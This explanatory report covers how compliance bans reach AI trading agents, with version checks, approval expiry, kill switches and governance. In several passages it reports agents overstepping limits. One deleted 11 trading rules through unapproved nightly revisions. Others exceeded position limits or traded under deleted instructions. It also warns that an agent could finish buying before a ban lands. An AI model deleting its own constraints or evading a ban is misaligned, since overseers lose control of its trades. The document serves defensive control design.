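Suppose version 3 of a strategy sells Nvidia shares below $140. One proposal raises that price to $150, and another adds a rule for buying more. Both start from version 3, so the second still contains the $140 rule. If Zhang approved the first and then the second, the second would restore the $140 price without warning. A reviewer found this flaw before the code went live, so a proposal can be applied only if the current file exactly matches the version it started from. On 8 September the software marked three chat drafts as superseded by newer proposals and cancelled their approval links.

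The last two checks stop the agent from expanding its own powers, but they don't protect the trading rules. In the weeks when the nightly changes needed no approval, the agent deleted 11 rules. If a compliance officer had written the ban on the brewer's shares into a strategy file, the agent could have deleted it that night in a revision that passed every check. A ban therefore belongs in a list that the agent cannot edit, like the one that holds AllPath's account-wide limits.

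### The cost of an exact match

Requiring an exact match also blocks proposals after harmless edits. If someone corrects a spelling mistake in the file, every proposal based on the old text fails. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often this happens in computer administration tasks, such as restarting jobs and granting access. They changed a record after an agent had read it but before the agent acted. When the change was harmless, a version check still blocked the action 80% of the time, while a narrower check, covering only the facts that made the action safe, never blocked it.

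Both checks stopped every unsafe action of the kinds the designers had planned for. When the researchers tried five hazards that the narrower check did not cover, it missed all five, while the version check caught three. For AllPath's nightly edits, the version check, which requires an exact match, is the better choice because the agent can redraft a blocked proposal. An urgent ban, however, shouldn't fail because a colleague has just fixed a typo. If the ban is a separate entry in a list, it can take effect whatever else has changed.

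The version number must also come from the system's own records. When Zheng and colleagues took the version number from the model's output, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, compared with none when software recorded which version the model had read. A model that read version 17 but gave the number as 18 could pass the check if someone had just created version 18. AllPath avoids this problem by storing a copy of the original file with each proposal.

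### Why value limits never block the closing of an option

AllPath's gate limits how much the agent can spend on options, but no value limit applies when it closes an option position. Suppose the limit were $2,000 an order and an option bought for $1,500 had risen to $2,500. A limit on every order would block the sale, and the option might expire worthless. AllPath opens option positions only by buying, so selling an option reduces what the account can lose on it. The daily limit on the number of trades still applies and could block a sale on a busy day.

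The exemption doesn't guarantee that the agent can close its positions either. Once, a program that AllPath needed for option orders went missing for two and a half hours, and 18 attempts to close positions failed. The agent had already sold the related shares. A firm that relies on closing positions needs a second way to send orders to its broker.

The exemption should also cover only value limits, so that the compliance ban on the brewer's shares, for example, still stops the bank from selling options on them.

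### Changes with and without approval

Until 27 August, every nightly proposal needed Zhang's approval. From that evening, those that passed the code checks took effect automatically, but changes drafted in the chat still needed approval. A second simulated account came under this arrangement on 14 September.

| | Nightly, with approval | Nightly, automatic | Chat, with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
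| Period | 11–27 August | 27 August–2 October | 27 August–2 October |
| Proposals | 6 | 56 | 57 |
| Applied | 4 | 56 | 53 |
| Rejected by Zhang | 2 | none | 1 |
| Superseded | none | none | 3 |
| Time from proposal to decision | Median 8.8 hours | About 2 minutes | – |

When approval was required, the fastest decision took 11 minutes and the slowest took 80.7 hours, over a weekend. These delays matter little for strategies that hold shares for weeks, but an urgent ban in the same queue could arrive a day late.

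Zhang rejected two nightly proposals that had passed the code checks. In both cases, prices had risen above the levels at which the strategy's rules allowed buying, and the agent proposed buying closer to the current price. Zhang considered the chip industry cyclical and preferred to wait for prices to fall. The code checks could confirm that the files were valid but could not settle a disagreement about the market.

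In its first revision, the agent also found that a limit on the Nvidia holding had never worked. The file recorded holdings as decimals, with 20% of the account written as 0.2, but the rule allowed purchases while the holding was below 12, meaning 12%. A holding can't exceed 1 on that scale, so the rule never blocked a purchase. The agent proposed rewriting the limits as decimals, and Zhang approved. A firm that injects a new rule can catch this kind of error by sending a test order that the rule should reject.

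The automatic changes tightened some rules and loosened others. When they altered the price at which a strategy would sell to limit a loss, they moved it closer to the market four times and further away five times. But Zhang later removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent added, after a median of eight days. The median partly reflects a single decision, because four of those removals were copies of one rule for selling options, which the agent added to four strategies on 31 August and Zhang removed from all four on 8 September.

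Zhang and Li interpret the removals as delayed human review rather than a lack of it. That is reasonable, but a rule that stays in force for eight days can trigger many orders before anyone reviews it. The removals also don't prove that the rules were bad, because Zhang may have been reorganising the strategies for other reasons. A later nightly review removed two more of the 19, and Zhang may not have checked the six that remained.

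One operator's experience shows that a person may reject a change that passes every code check, and that approval can take hours when the reviewer is busy. It can't establish whether automatic changes are more dangerous, because only six proposals went through the first arrangement, the market changed between the two periods, and the person making the decisions also assessed them. No real money was at risk, which may have made Zhang more relaxed than a professional would be. AllPath was designed to bring back approval if the account fell too far below its peak, but this never happened, so the safeguard remains untested.

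A high approval rate can also mean that people are approving proposals without reviewing them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for firms to describe an agent's autonomy and test the description. Under this standard, a firm's claim about how much its agent does alone would fail if the approval logs showed that people accepted proposals by reflex. Zhang approved 93% of the chat proposals but had probably asked for many of them, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention.

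### Approvals that go out of date

Some of AllPath's orders also needed approval, and prices moved while the orders waited. In a note to itself, the agent recorded delays of about 20 to 120 minutes. One rule was meant to take profits on shares in the chipmaker Micron above $1,050, but the sale went through at $1,038. The agent concluded that it should treat trigger prices as zones of about 1% either way and not count trades within them as faults. That is a fair way to judge late trades, but if the model itself applied a legal limit on holdings, a similar note could lead it to allow holdings over the limit without anyone changing the rule.

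AllPath's approval page shows how far the price has moved since a rule triggered. In a sample screen, a rule to buy AMD shares below $155 triggered at $154.62, but the current price is $164.15. The reviewer can see that the rule's condition no longer holds, but the page still allows approval.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often approvals go out of date in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a program that assigns computing jobs. Of the approvals that were correct when given, between 3.4% and 24.7% had become wrong eight simulation steps later, depending on the system. Their remedy gives each approval an expiry time, roughly:

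time until expiry = distance from the limit ÷ recent speed of change

For example, an order may be allowed to buy only below $155. If the price is $153 and has been moving by about 50 cents a minute, the approval lasts four minutes. The method reduced the share of outdated approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. A sudden jump in price can still invalidate an approval before it expires, and a very short expiry time would block many good orders.

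Checking the conditions again as the software sends the order is safer. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, argues for such a check on agents' actions in general. He examined 17 security flaws that developers had fixed in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. If a compliance officer issues a ban while an order is waiting, the final check should include the ban, even if someone approved the order earlier.

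### Rules that were not in force

AllPath's gates did not catch its most worrying failures. For several days, all four of its live strategies had draft status, so the watcher ignored them and their loss-limiting sales were switched off. Every page showed the strategies as normal, and the gate had no order to reject. Zhang found the problem by hand, and AllPath now puts a permanent warning on any strategy the watcher is not monitoring.

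In another incident, the broker's system replied "success" to option orders sent while the market was closed, but gave no order numbers. AllPath logged the orders as submitted although they didn't exist, which used up five rules that could each fire only once. Zhang noticed the problem while reading the log, and the software now treats a reply without an order number as an error. AllPath had also displayed one order's submission time, 4:27 p.m. on a Monday, as the time of the trade, which took place at 9:34 the next morning. An officer who read such a screen could think a position was closed when the order was still waiting.

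Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe similar faults in two much larger groups of agents they built and studied, in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. Over one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without the automatic exit meant to protect them. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that its user had deleted, and was still citing the text three weeks later. AllPath's watcher reads only the current file, so a deleted rule stops working there, but the nightly review could propose it again if the model had kept a note of it.

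Barton and colleagues also found that their two systems handled conflicting instructions in opposite ways. Users of both could write a strategy in words and set a slider for how often the agent traded. In the first system, the slider limited trading even if the text called for more. In the second, the text often overrode the slider, so turning the slider down might not have restrained the agent. Anyone who adds a restriction needs to know which setting takes priority and to check the agent's next orders.

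### Positions closed outside the agent's rules

Hygentra, a company that develops trading agents, found similar gaps in a study of four of its own agents over six and a half months. The study, *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026), examined 2,627 closed positions, 18% of them from real orders and the rest simulated. Something other than the agent's own exit rules closed 323 of these positions (12.3%). The causes included software that corrected the company's records to match the exchange's, events at the exchange, and the end of a trading run, so the figure does not measure how often people intervened.

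From 13 to 25 August, a deliberate configuration change stopped Hygentra's software from applying the agents' loss limits and profit targets. Other processes closed 30 positions during that time. One agent's returns across all its trades added up to 9.9 percentage points, but to −4.7 when those positions were excluded.

Each agent also had a limit of five open positions at a time, but one exceeded it for 28 days and reached seven. The company could identify the breach afterwards from its trade log. A gate with an accurate count of open positions could have stopped the agent from opening a sixth.

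## Carrying a ban or a new rule to every trading agent

AllPath had a single operator and a handful of strategies. A large bank may run dozens of agents that reach the market through different desks, gates and brokers, and a ban on the brewer's shares fails if any of those routes stays open. *Propagation* means getting a directive from the person who issues it to every point that must apply it.

No published standard covers the whole task of carrying a ban or new rule to every trading agent, but most of the parts exist. Exchanges and trading platforms already offer halt messages, kill switches, bulk cancellations and independent records of a firm's orders. The design below combines these parts. Its directive record, order of steps and levels of testing are proposals, and no public evidence shows that any firm has tried the combination.

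### Channels that already exist

Exchanges routinely send bans that software can read. Nasdaq sends a message on its market data feed whenever a stock's trading status changes. The message gives the stock's symbol, its new state (halted, paused, quotes only, or trading), the time and a code for the reason.

Nasdaq also uses the same feed to switch on a US rule that restricts short selling in a stock after its price drops sharply during the day. Firms can program the restriction in advance, so Nasdaq needs to send only the stock's symbol and one character. In September 2008, by contrast, firms had one night to turn a written order into code.

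Only an exchange can send those messages, but firms, brokers and clearing firms have other channels. The FIX Trading Community, which maintains the FIX standard, sets out a request to halt a party's trading. Onix Solutions' *FIX 5.0 SP2 : OrderMassCancelRequest &lt;q&gt; message* describes a FIX request to cancel many orders at once. Nasdaq has a kill switch for shares, and Trading Technologies' *Trading Kill Switch MiFID II* explains how to disable trading on its widely used platform.

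| Channel | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FIX halt request | One party's trading, if necessary only in one market or security | Depends on the recipient supporting it |
| FIX mass cancel | Resting orders, by security, side, market or party | New orders |
| CME Group's kill switch | New orders and most resting ones, for a connection, trading firm or clearing firm | Mass quotes |
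| Nasdaq's kill switch | New orders and most resting ones under one firm identifier | Orders already routed to other exchanges, and trading on Nasdaq's two smaller share markets |
| Trading Technologies' platform | Trading by one user, one account or the whole company | Resting orders and running algorithms, which staff stop separately |

Nasdaq's switch is an automatic spending limit. According to Nasdaq, it trips when the value of a firm's trades passes a limit the firm has set. To trip it by hand, the firm lowers the limit below the amount it has already traded. Resetting the switch requires a telephone call.

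Blocking new orders and cancelling old ones are usually separate actions. Cboe's futures exchange used to accept one message that did both, but according to Cboe's *Order Cancel Request*, since 24 August 2026 it has rejected any mass cancel that includes the lockout instruction. If a firm's emergency script still sent the combined message, the exchange would reject all of it, so the firm's orders would stay in the market and its agents could send more.

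A block can even stop a cancellation. CME Group's *Message Impact* lists requests to cancel quotes or orders in a particular instrument among the messages that its kill switch blocks. A request to cancel all of a firm's quotes still gets through. The switch leaves mass quotes in the market, so a firm that uses it has to send that broader request afterward.

Exchanges have begun to extend some blocks across a firm's connections themselves. CME Group planned to introduce a function in the second quarter of 2026 that links a firm's connections for options quotes, according to FX News Group's *CME Group to introduce new MQP Session Linking functionality*. When quote protection triggers on one connection, the exchange cancels the quotes on all linked connections and rejects new quotes.

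A firm can use a policy engine to keep rules separate from the programs that must follow them. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, discuss two such engines, Open Policy Agent and Cedar, which mainly decide whether a user or program may access a resource. They propose AgentBound, a system that checks whether an agent that already has access should take a particular action now. It compares each action with the powers delegated to the agent, a policy signed by the agent's owner, and the terms of the site where the action would take effect. Nobody can edit a signed policy, so any change requires a new version. AgentBound is a general design with no published test results, but several of its ideas suit trading.

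### What a directive has to contain

The officer's ban on the brewer might look like this, assuming the bank's lawyers have already advised that it may cancel resting orders in such a case:

```
DIRECTIVE 147, version 1

Issuer       Compliance officer on duty
Legal basis  Market abuse rules (inside information)
Scope        All the brewer's shares, bonds and
             derivatives, listed by code
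             All agents, desks, accounts and brokers
Effect       New orders and amendments: reject
             Resting orders: cancel
             Existing positions: keep
Start        On receipt
Expiry       Friday, 5:00 p.m. London time
             If nobody acts: continue, alert compliance
Reason       In a file open only to compliance staff
             Text for agents: "Blocked by compliance.
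             Do not resend or reroute."
Signature    The officer's, covering every line above
```

A ban needs to state separately how it affects new orders, resting orders and positions, because the law may treat them differently. It also needs to cover amendments. Otherwise, an agent that cannot send a new order might raise a resting order from 500 shares to 5,000. FIA recommends rechecking an order's size and price after every modification.

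If a ban has an expiry date, someone has to reconsider it, as the SEC had to in 2008. But a ban based on confidential information shouldn't end just because the compliance officer was away. The record of the ban therefore includes what happens if nobody acts before the expiry date. A temporary limit for a volatile afternoon could lapse automatically.

Each gate uses the version number to identify the latest instruction. If the officer later narrows the ban, she issues version 2, and a gate that has applied it ignores any copy of version 1 that arrives late. The signature is a code computed from the record and a secret key that only the officer holds. A gate can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the record has changed. An old, genuine instruction would still pass this check if someone resent it, so the gate also needs the version number to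 reject it.

FIX's halt request covers only part of this record. It has fields for the requesting party and its role, the party to stop, the market, the security, the time and a free-text comment. According to the software company InfoReach, the request's three possible actions are suspend, halt trading and reinstate, so it has no code for close-only. It also has no fields for an expiry date, a legal basis or a version, and the standard has deprecated its signature fields. A bank could use the request to pass the ban to a broker, with "147, version 1" in the comment, but would have to keep the full record itself.

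### The order of the steps

| Step | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Update the gates | Each gate checks the signature and starts rejecting orders | Gates are established, the signed record is a proposal |
| 2. Cancel resting orders | The bank sends a mass cancel to each exchange | Established |
| 3. Tell the agents | Each agent receives the neutral text | Proposal |
| 4. Collect acknowledgements | Gates and exchanges confirm what they did | Established for exchanges, a proposal for gates |
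| 5. Reconcile | The bank compares its records with the exchanges' | Established |

The bank applies the ban at its gates before cancelling orders, because agents can replace cancelled orders while the gates are open. It can cancel the orders that came through a gate as soon as that gate confirms the ban, without waiting for the others.

Telling the agents first would be slow and guarantee little. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, describe an event in which 3,505 agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. The agents' software read the latest settings before every decision, but each agent made only 12 to 15 decisions an hour, so a new instruction could wait up to five minutes. A fast execution algorithm directed by such a model could keep buying all that time. Advance notice could also backfire,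 because an agent told of a ban two seconds before the gate applies it could use that time to finish buying.

The gate must let cancel requests through. If it rejected every message about the brewer, the bank could not remove the orders it had already placed. FIA likewise says that limits on message rates should never block a cancellation. It also recommends a way to cancel orders that does not depend on the trading connection, in case that connection has failed.

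As a gentler alternative, FIX lets a firm ask an exchange to suspend a group of orders and release them later, according to Onix Solutions' *FIX 5.0 SP2 : OrderMassActionRequest &lt;CA&gt; message*. On exchanges that support the message, this would suit a ban that may last only minutes.

The agents' instructions still need to mention the ban, or the agents may waste time resending orders. The ban belongs near the top, above any advice on how often to trade. In tests before the event, Barton and colleagues moved one sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph of the agents' instructions to the first, and the share of decisions in which the agents' reasoning mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%.

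A gate's acknowledgement should include the directive's number and version, the time the gate applied it, and a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the gate's full list of bans. If two gates return different fingerprints, one of them is missing a ban, perhaps an older one. If a gate doesn't acknowledge the directive within a second, staff should cut its connection to the market.

Exchanges can acknowledge a mass cancel with a count of the orders cancelled. Cboe's *Purge Request Message Fields* offers this count in a single reply. Suppose the bank's records show 14 resting orders in the brewer and the exchange reports cancelling 13. The remaining order may have traded while the request was on its way, or it may still be live, so someone has to check.

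An agent's acknowledgement is much weaker evidence of compliance, since an agent can confirm a rule and then break it. With AgentBound, the agent and the checking service instead both sign a receipt for every decision, which records the action, the rule versions and the result. An auditor can later repeat the check with the same versions. But an order that bypasses the service has no receipt.

Reconciliation catches those orders because it relies on the exchange's records. Many exchanges provide a drop copy, a near-real-time report of a firm's trades that may also list rejected, changed and cancelled orders. FIA recommends comparing the drop copy with the firm's own records.

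A clearing firm can block an account and cancel its orders, but CME Group's *RMI API Cancel Functionality* shows that the two requests can cover different accounts. The block ignores capitalization in the account's name, while the cancellation is case-sensitive. If the firm enters "AbCdE", the block also covers an account recorded as "abcde", but that account's resting orders stay in the market. Both requests could appear to have worked, and the firm would discover the remaining orders only by checking which orders are still live.

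### How many orders get through

Until the ban reaches the gates, forbidden orders can pass. Their number is at most:

orders that get through ≤ orders per second × delay in seconds

Suppose the bank runs 40 agents and each sends 5 orders a second, or 200 in total. Its system might push a ban to the gates as soon as the officer signs it, or the gates might check for new bans at intervals. If each order is worth £5,000, the most that can get through is:

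| How the ban reaches the gates | Longest delay | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed at once | 0.2 seconds | 40 | £200,000 |
| Gates check every second | 1 second | 200 | £1 million |
| Gates check every minute | 60 seconds | 12,000 | £60 million |
| New restriction takes 15 minutes, the longest at Interactive Brokers | 900 seconds | 180,000 | £900 million |

With checks every minute, a ban issued at a random moment waits 30 seconds on average, so the typical figure is 6,000 orders rather than 12,000.

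If the gates differ in speed, the slowest can account for most of the orders that get through after a ban. Suppose 40 agents each send five orders a second. 38 use gates that apply the ban within 0.2 seconds, and two use an old gate that checks for changes once a minute. The fast gates would let through up to 38 orders in total and the old one up to 600, or 94% of the total. Replacing the old gate would therefore help far more than speeding up the others.

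These figures are upper limits because they assume every order is in the brewer. If the agents spread their orders evenly over 500 companies, about 24 of 12,000 orders would be in the brewer. A firm shouldn't rely on that average, though, because agents often crowd into the same trade. On the third day of the event that Barton and colleagues studied, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour, although they could not communicate with each other.

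People usually add more delay than the network does. If the officer spends three minutes finding the right form and the brewer's security codes, the agents can send 36,000 orders in that time. Halving the 0.2-second push would prevent 20 orders. So the bank should prepare a form that fills in the codes when she types the company's name.

When a ban has a known start time, as the Chinese telecoms ban did, the bank can send it to the gates days ahead. Network delay then no longer matters, as long as the gates' clocks are accurate.

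### Permissions that expire

These calculations assume that the ban arrives. A gate that lost contact with the compliance system would keep applying outdated rules until contact was restored. To prevent this, the bank can give each gate a permission that expires unless the compliance system regularly confirms that the gate's list is current. If five seconds pass without a confirmation, the gate stops accepting new orders.

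Trading systems already use versions of this idea. According to *What is the Auto-Cancel All Open Orders (Kill-Switch) feature?*, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance lets market makers set a countdown that restarts whenever their software sends a signal. If the countdown runs out, Binance cancels their open orders. Some systems also treat missing information as a reason not to trade. Nasdaq tells firms to assume that a stock is halted if it's missing from the list sent before the open, and Cboe's *Trading Status Message Fields* gives the same advice for a futures contract with no status message. FIA recommends blocking orders in any instrument for which nobody has set a size limit.

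AgentBound is designed for AI agents that work in repeated cycles. The owner grants a long-term authority that cannot itself be used to act. For each cycle, the system issues a short-lived permission tied to the newest version of the owner's policy. Kaul and colleagues say policy changes reach the agent in later cycles, so a ban that arrives during one cycle might not take effect until a later one. A trading gate should therefore check for new bans at every order.

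The price of expiring permissions is false stops. Suppose the link between the gates and the compliance system fails for more than one second 60 times a year, for more than five seconds 12 times, and for more than a minute twice. If the system renews permissions almost continuously, the bank faces roughly this choice:

| Permission lasts | Most orders sent under old rules | False stops a year |
|---|---|---|
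| 1 second | 200 | 60 |
| 5 seconds | 1,000 | 12 |
| 60 seconds | 12,000 | 2 |

Each false stop could leave an options market maker unable to hedge. Allowing a disconnected gate to make only closing trades isn't safe either, because the ban it missed may forbid them, as the one on the brewer does. The bank could agree in advance on a few instruments that a disconnected gate may still trade, such as futures on a broad share index, which a ban on one company is unlikely to cover. It also needs a second compliance system on a separate network, because otherwise one failure would stop every gate and take the whole bank out of the market.

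Whether to cancel resting orders needs a separate decision. FIA wants cancellation after a lost connection to be optional, because cancelling orders can increase a firm's risk as well as reduce it. For example, if half of a hedge has traded, cancelling the other half leaves the firm exposed.

A gate that restarts must load every current ban before it accepts an order. One model is the US market data service described in UTP Plan's *UTP Snap-Shot V1.0 Interface Specification*, which sends a firm the halts and short-selling restrictions in force when the firm logs on. Numbering the directives also helps, because a gate that receives directive 148 right after 146 can request 147.

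### Conflicts, closing trades and hedges

When several directives apply to the same order, the simplest policy is to apply the strictest one. AgentBound follows this policy. Each set of rules can permit an action, send it for review or deny it, and a single denial is final. A reviewer's approval satisfies the rule that required the review but can't cancel a denial under another rule.

CME Group's kill switch works in a similar way, since lifting a block at one level leaves the others in place. According to CME Group, a trading firm and its clearing firm can see but not remove each other's blocks. Within the trading firm, however, one administrator can remove a block that a colleague applied. The bank's system should therefore keep each directive separate, so that a risk manager who lifts a stop on all trading at noon does not also lift the officer's ban on the brewer.

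Under this policy, an exception has to be part of the ban itself. A separate permission for one client's order would have no effect, because the ban is stricter, so the officer has to issue version 2 of directive 147 with the exception included. This takes longer than adding a name to a whitelist, but it means a forgotten permission from last year can't override the ban.

When a ban conflicts with a duty to sell, a person still has to decide which to follow, because the gate will enforce the ban. The compliance system should compare each new directive with those in force and alert someone to any conflict before the deadline for selling passes.

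Close-only directives need a careful count of resting orders. Suppose the bank holds 4,000 shares of an airline under a close-only ban, and two agents each send an order to sell 4,000. Either order alone would close the position, but together they would leave the bank short by 4,000 shares. The gate should accept a sale only if:

size of the sale + resting orders to sell ≤ shares held

FIA recommends counting waiting orders this way for position limits. With two gates, each might accept one of the orders before the other order shows up in its records. The bank can avoid this by sending all closing trades through one gate, or by letting each gate approve sales of up to 2,000 shares.

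Hedges are harder, because a trade that closes one position may increase the bank's overall risk. Suppose the bank has sold put options covering 10,000 of the airline's shares. At the current price, the options expose it to the same gains and losses as owning 5,000 shares, so it has sold 5,000 short to offset them. If the share price falls and the options start to behave like 7,000 shares, the bank needs to sell another 2,000 short. A close-only gate that checks only the share position would reject this sale because it increases the short position. But it would let the bank buy back all 5,000 shares, leaving the options unhedged.

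A better rule is to accept only orders that bring the bank's total exposure to the company closer to zero. The gate would accept an order to sell 2,000 shares, which would reduce the exposure from 2,000 to zero, and reject an order to buy 5,000, which would raise it to 7,000. The rule depends on a current estimate of how each option responds to the share price. If the estimate is out of date, the gate should fall back on a complete ban and alert the options desk.

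### How much testing a new rule needs

The officer needs her ban within a second, but new trading code can take weeks to test. ESMA expects firms to test pre-trade controls before using them. A firm can reconcile speed with testing by doing most of the tests before it needs the rule. How much remains to be done on the day depends on what is new:

| What is new | Example | Checks before it takes effect | Trading in the meantime |
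|---|---|---|---|
| A name in a tested type of rule | Ban the brewer | Confirm the security codes | Continues for a fraction of a second |
| A combination of tested conditions | No short sales of the brewer in the last hour of trading | Automatic tests, a replay of recent orders and a second person's review | Continues if the rule can wait, otherwise a simple ban applies |
| The logic itself | No purchases in the two days before the bank publishes research on a company | Full testing and approval | Stops in the companies concerned |

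Adding a name to the list changes only the data. The bank tested the rule when it built the list, so the main risk is now a wrong or missing stock code. A test order can reveal this mistake after the ban takes effect, but the gate must keep test orders that pass the check from reaching the market, or a failed test would buy real shares. FIX's halt request has an optional marker for test messages, which could help firms rehearse with their brokers.

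A new combination of conditions carries more risk, even though the bank has tested each one separately. For example, if one condition uses London time and another uses the exchange's local time, both could pass their own tests and still block the wrong hour when combined. A policy engine helps because staff can assemble conditions from an approved set without changing the trading code, and software can test the result within minutes.

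New logic shouldn't go live in a hurry. Knight's staff changed their router's code while it was trading and made the damage worse. For the research rule, the cruder ban covers every company the department covers and needs only a list of company names. It can stay in place while programmers take their time writing the precise rule.

Before lifting the ban, compliance officers should replay past orders, say last month's, against the draft rule to see which ones it would have rejected. If the draft counted calendar days instead of trading days, the results would show that it accepted Friday purchases ahead of Monday research. The replay may also reveal lawful orders that the draft would block, such as purchases the bank had to make for a client.

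Replaying old orders cannot show how agents will react to the new rule, because the agents sent those orders without it. The bank has to run the agents again to find out. Before their event, Barton and colleagues compared drafts of the agents' instructions by replaying 3,000 recorded situations, and also ran groups of about 2,000 test agents through many consecutive decisions. In one draft, they tried to slow the agents gently by stating, for each activity setting, a minimum share of decisions that should end without a trade. Agents on the most active setting then traded in 8.3% of their decisions, while those on the middle setting traded in 10.7%, a result that someone reading the draft would probably not have predicted. After the researchers replaced the numbers with comparisons in words, agents on more active settings again traded more often.

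After these tests, the bank can still limit the damage from any remaining mistake in the rule by letting its agents buy again in stages. If only two of its 40 agents start first, they can send at most 10 orders a second, a twentieth of the usual maximum.

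## Who may issue, change and lift a directive, and what must be recorded

If a bank can apply a ban at every gate within a second, a mistaken or self-serving ban takes effect just as quickly. The bank therefore has to decide beforehand who may issue a ban, who may lift it and what they must record. The US broker Robinhood had a contractual right to restrict its customers' trading when it stopped them from buying GameStop shares on 28 January 2021, but its reasons were so unclear to outsiders that the lawsuits lasted more than four years.

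### The GameStop restriction

In January 2021, private investors who followed each other on social media rushed to buy shares in GameStop, a US video game retailer, and a few other companies. Several large investors had sold GameStop short. GameStop's share price rose more than 700% between 21 and 27 January, according to Judge Grant's 2023 appeal court opinion in *In re: January 2021 Short Squeeze Trading Litigation*.

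Because US share trades still took two days to settle, the clearing house made brokers deposit their own money in case a buyer failed to pay. It required more when trading was heavy or prices moved sharply. On the morning of 27 January it required $282 million from Robinhood. The sequence below is based on an investigation by staff of the House Financial Services Committee and a second appeal opinion, by Judge Branch (2024), which draws on the investors' complaint.

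| 28 January, New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 1:00 a.m. | Robinhood tells customers they can't buy more options on GameStop or the cinema chain AMC |
| 5:11 a.m. | The clearing house raises the deposit to $3.7 billion, with about $3 billion still to pay by 10:00 |
| 6:30 to 7:15 a.m. | Operations staff and executives start meeting, and in this and other early conversations decide to make several shares close-only |
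| 8:15 a.m. | Robinhood tells the clearing house about the restriction during a call on the deposit |
| 9:11 a.m. | The clearing house waives the largest charge, which leaves $734 million to pay |

The deposit explains much of the restriction, but not all. The block on buying options came four hours before the demand for it arrived. Staff had spent the previous day writing limits on customers' holdings, and executives later could not recall when that idea first came up. The restriction also stayed in place after the waiver removed most of the shortfall before the market opened.

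Robinhood still had reason to be cautious, because its deposit requirement rose back above $1 billion the next day. It needed $2.5 billion of new capital to return to unrestricted trading, according to its financial model. Robinhood could have recorded that figure as the condition for lifting the ban.

Many customers suspected a different motive. Citadel Securities, a market maker, filled many of their orders and paid Robinhood for them. Investors alleged that Citadel had bet against the shares and conspired with Robinhood to push prices down. The two firms had tense conversations on the evening of 27 January. According to the House committee's staff, they were arguing about Citadel's payments, which had risen sharply under Robinhood's pricing formula, and they agreed to cap the payments at $0.003 a share for GameStop. Neither firm's employees could say exactly when the talks had begun.

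Robinhood also hid its reasons. On 27 January a manager wrote to a colleague that the real reason for limiting trades was the firm's own risk, and added, "But we shouldn't expose that." The next evening, the chief executive said on television that there was "no liquidity problem".

No court decided whether the suspicion was right. Grant held that the customer agreement let Robinhood refuse any trade, at any time and without notice. Branch rejected the conspiracy claim because the investors had not shown harm to competition in a relevant market, so she did not need to decide whether the two firms had an agreement. Law Street Media's *Short Squeeze Litigation Update* reported that a judge let claims of market manipulation proceed in 2022. But the trial court refused in November 2023 to let those investors sue as a group, according to Robinhood's lawyers at Cravath. The court then sent the last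 four to arbitration and closed the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Several Robinhood Meme Stock Customers to Arbitrate as Case Ends* (2025).

The SEC's *Staff Report on Equity and Options Market Structure Conditions in Early 2021* (2021) did not settle the matter either. It has no legal force, and the law firm Goodwin (2021) dismissed it as little more than a secondhand retelling of events. According to the Investment Adviser Association, the report ended by calling the episode an opportunity to identify areas for further study.

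A half-page note written at 7:15 that morning could have recorded who made the decision, the deposit demanded, any outside firm consulted and the condition for lifting the restriction. A second note at 9:11 could have recorded why the restriction would continue after the waiver. People with a stake in the decision can write self-serving notes, but notes are harder than memories to adjust to later events.

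The clearing house had the same weakness. It waived $9.7 billion of charges for six firms that day without detailed written procedures. It later told the committee that it had feared wider damage to the market, but Robinhood's executives said nobody gave them a reason at the time. They could not tell whether restricting their customers' trading had helped them get the waiver.

### Who may stop, narrow, extend and lift

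Robinhood's contract gave the firm the right to restrict trading but left open which employee could use it. A bank can settle this with a table like the following, which is a proposal and goes beyond what the law requires:

| | Stop | Narrow | Extend | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer | Any agent, desk or security | Compliance bans, with a colleague | Compliance bans | Compliance bans, with a colleague |
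| Risk manager | Any agent or desk | Risk stops, with a colleague | Risk stops | Risk stops, with a colleague |
| Trader | Agents on the trader's own desk | No | No | No, but may ask risk management |
| Senior manager | Anything, including the whole firm | Own stops, with risk management | Own stops | Own stops, with risk management |
| Exchange | Orders on its own market | Its own blocks | Its own blocks | Its own blocks |
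| Regulator | Whatever its legal powers cover | By amending its order | Within any legal time limit | By a new order, or when a stated condition is met |

Only the function that issued a directive may change or lift it, because the others may not know the reason for it. A senior manager can stop all trading at the firm but cannot lift the ban on the brewer. If the head of trading objects to that ban, it stays in force until the dispute is settled.

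Narrowing a ban needs as much care as lifting it, because both allow trades that the ban had blocked. One person can extend a ban, because an extension is easier to reverse.

Traders need the power to stop their own agents because they may be the first to notice a problem, as Citigroup's trader was in 2022. Every role needs a named deputy, including on public holidays.

### One person to stop, two to restart

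One reason for this rule is that the bank usually loses some minutes of trading if an officer stops an agent by mistake, but can lose hundreds of millions of dollars, as Knight did, if she restarts a faulty one. People under pressure to resume business are also likely to be too optimistic about a repair.

A second reviewer helps only if they check independently. If each reviewer misses one fault in ten, two working independently would both miss about one in a hundred, but if the second only reads the first's summary, the pair would still miss close to one in ten. The second reviewer should therefore look at the agent's test orders and positions directly.

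There are good arguments against the rule. A stop can itself create risk by leaving an options desk unhedged, and that risk grows with each minute spent looking for a second signature. An officer who knows that restarting will be slow may also hesitate to stop an agent on mere suspicion, which would undo the main benefit of letting one person act alone.

A bank can keep the rule and reduce these drawbacks. For a risk stop, one risk manager could allow trades that reduce the bank's total exposure while the second reviewer checks the rest. If the second reviewer doesn't respond within, say, five minutes, the request would go to a deputy. A ban based on inside information should have no such shortcut, because it must hold even if the bank loses money.

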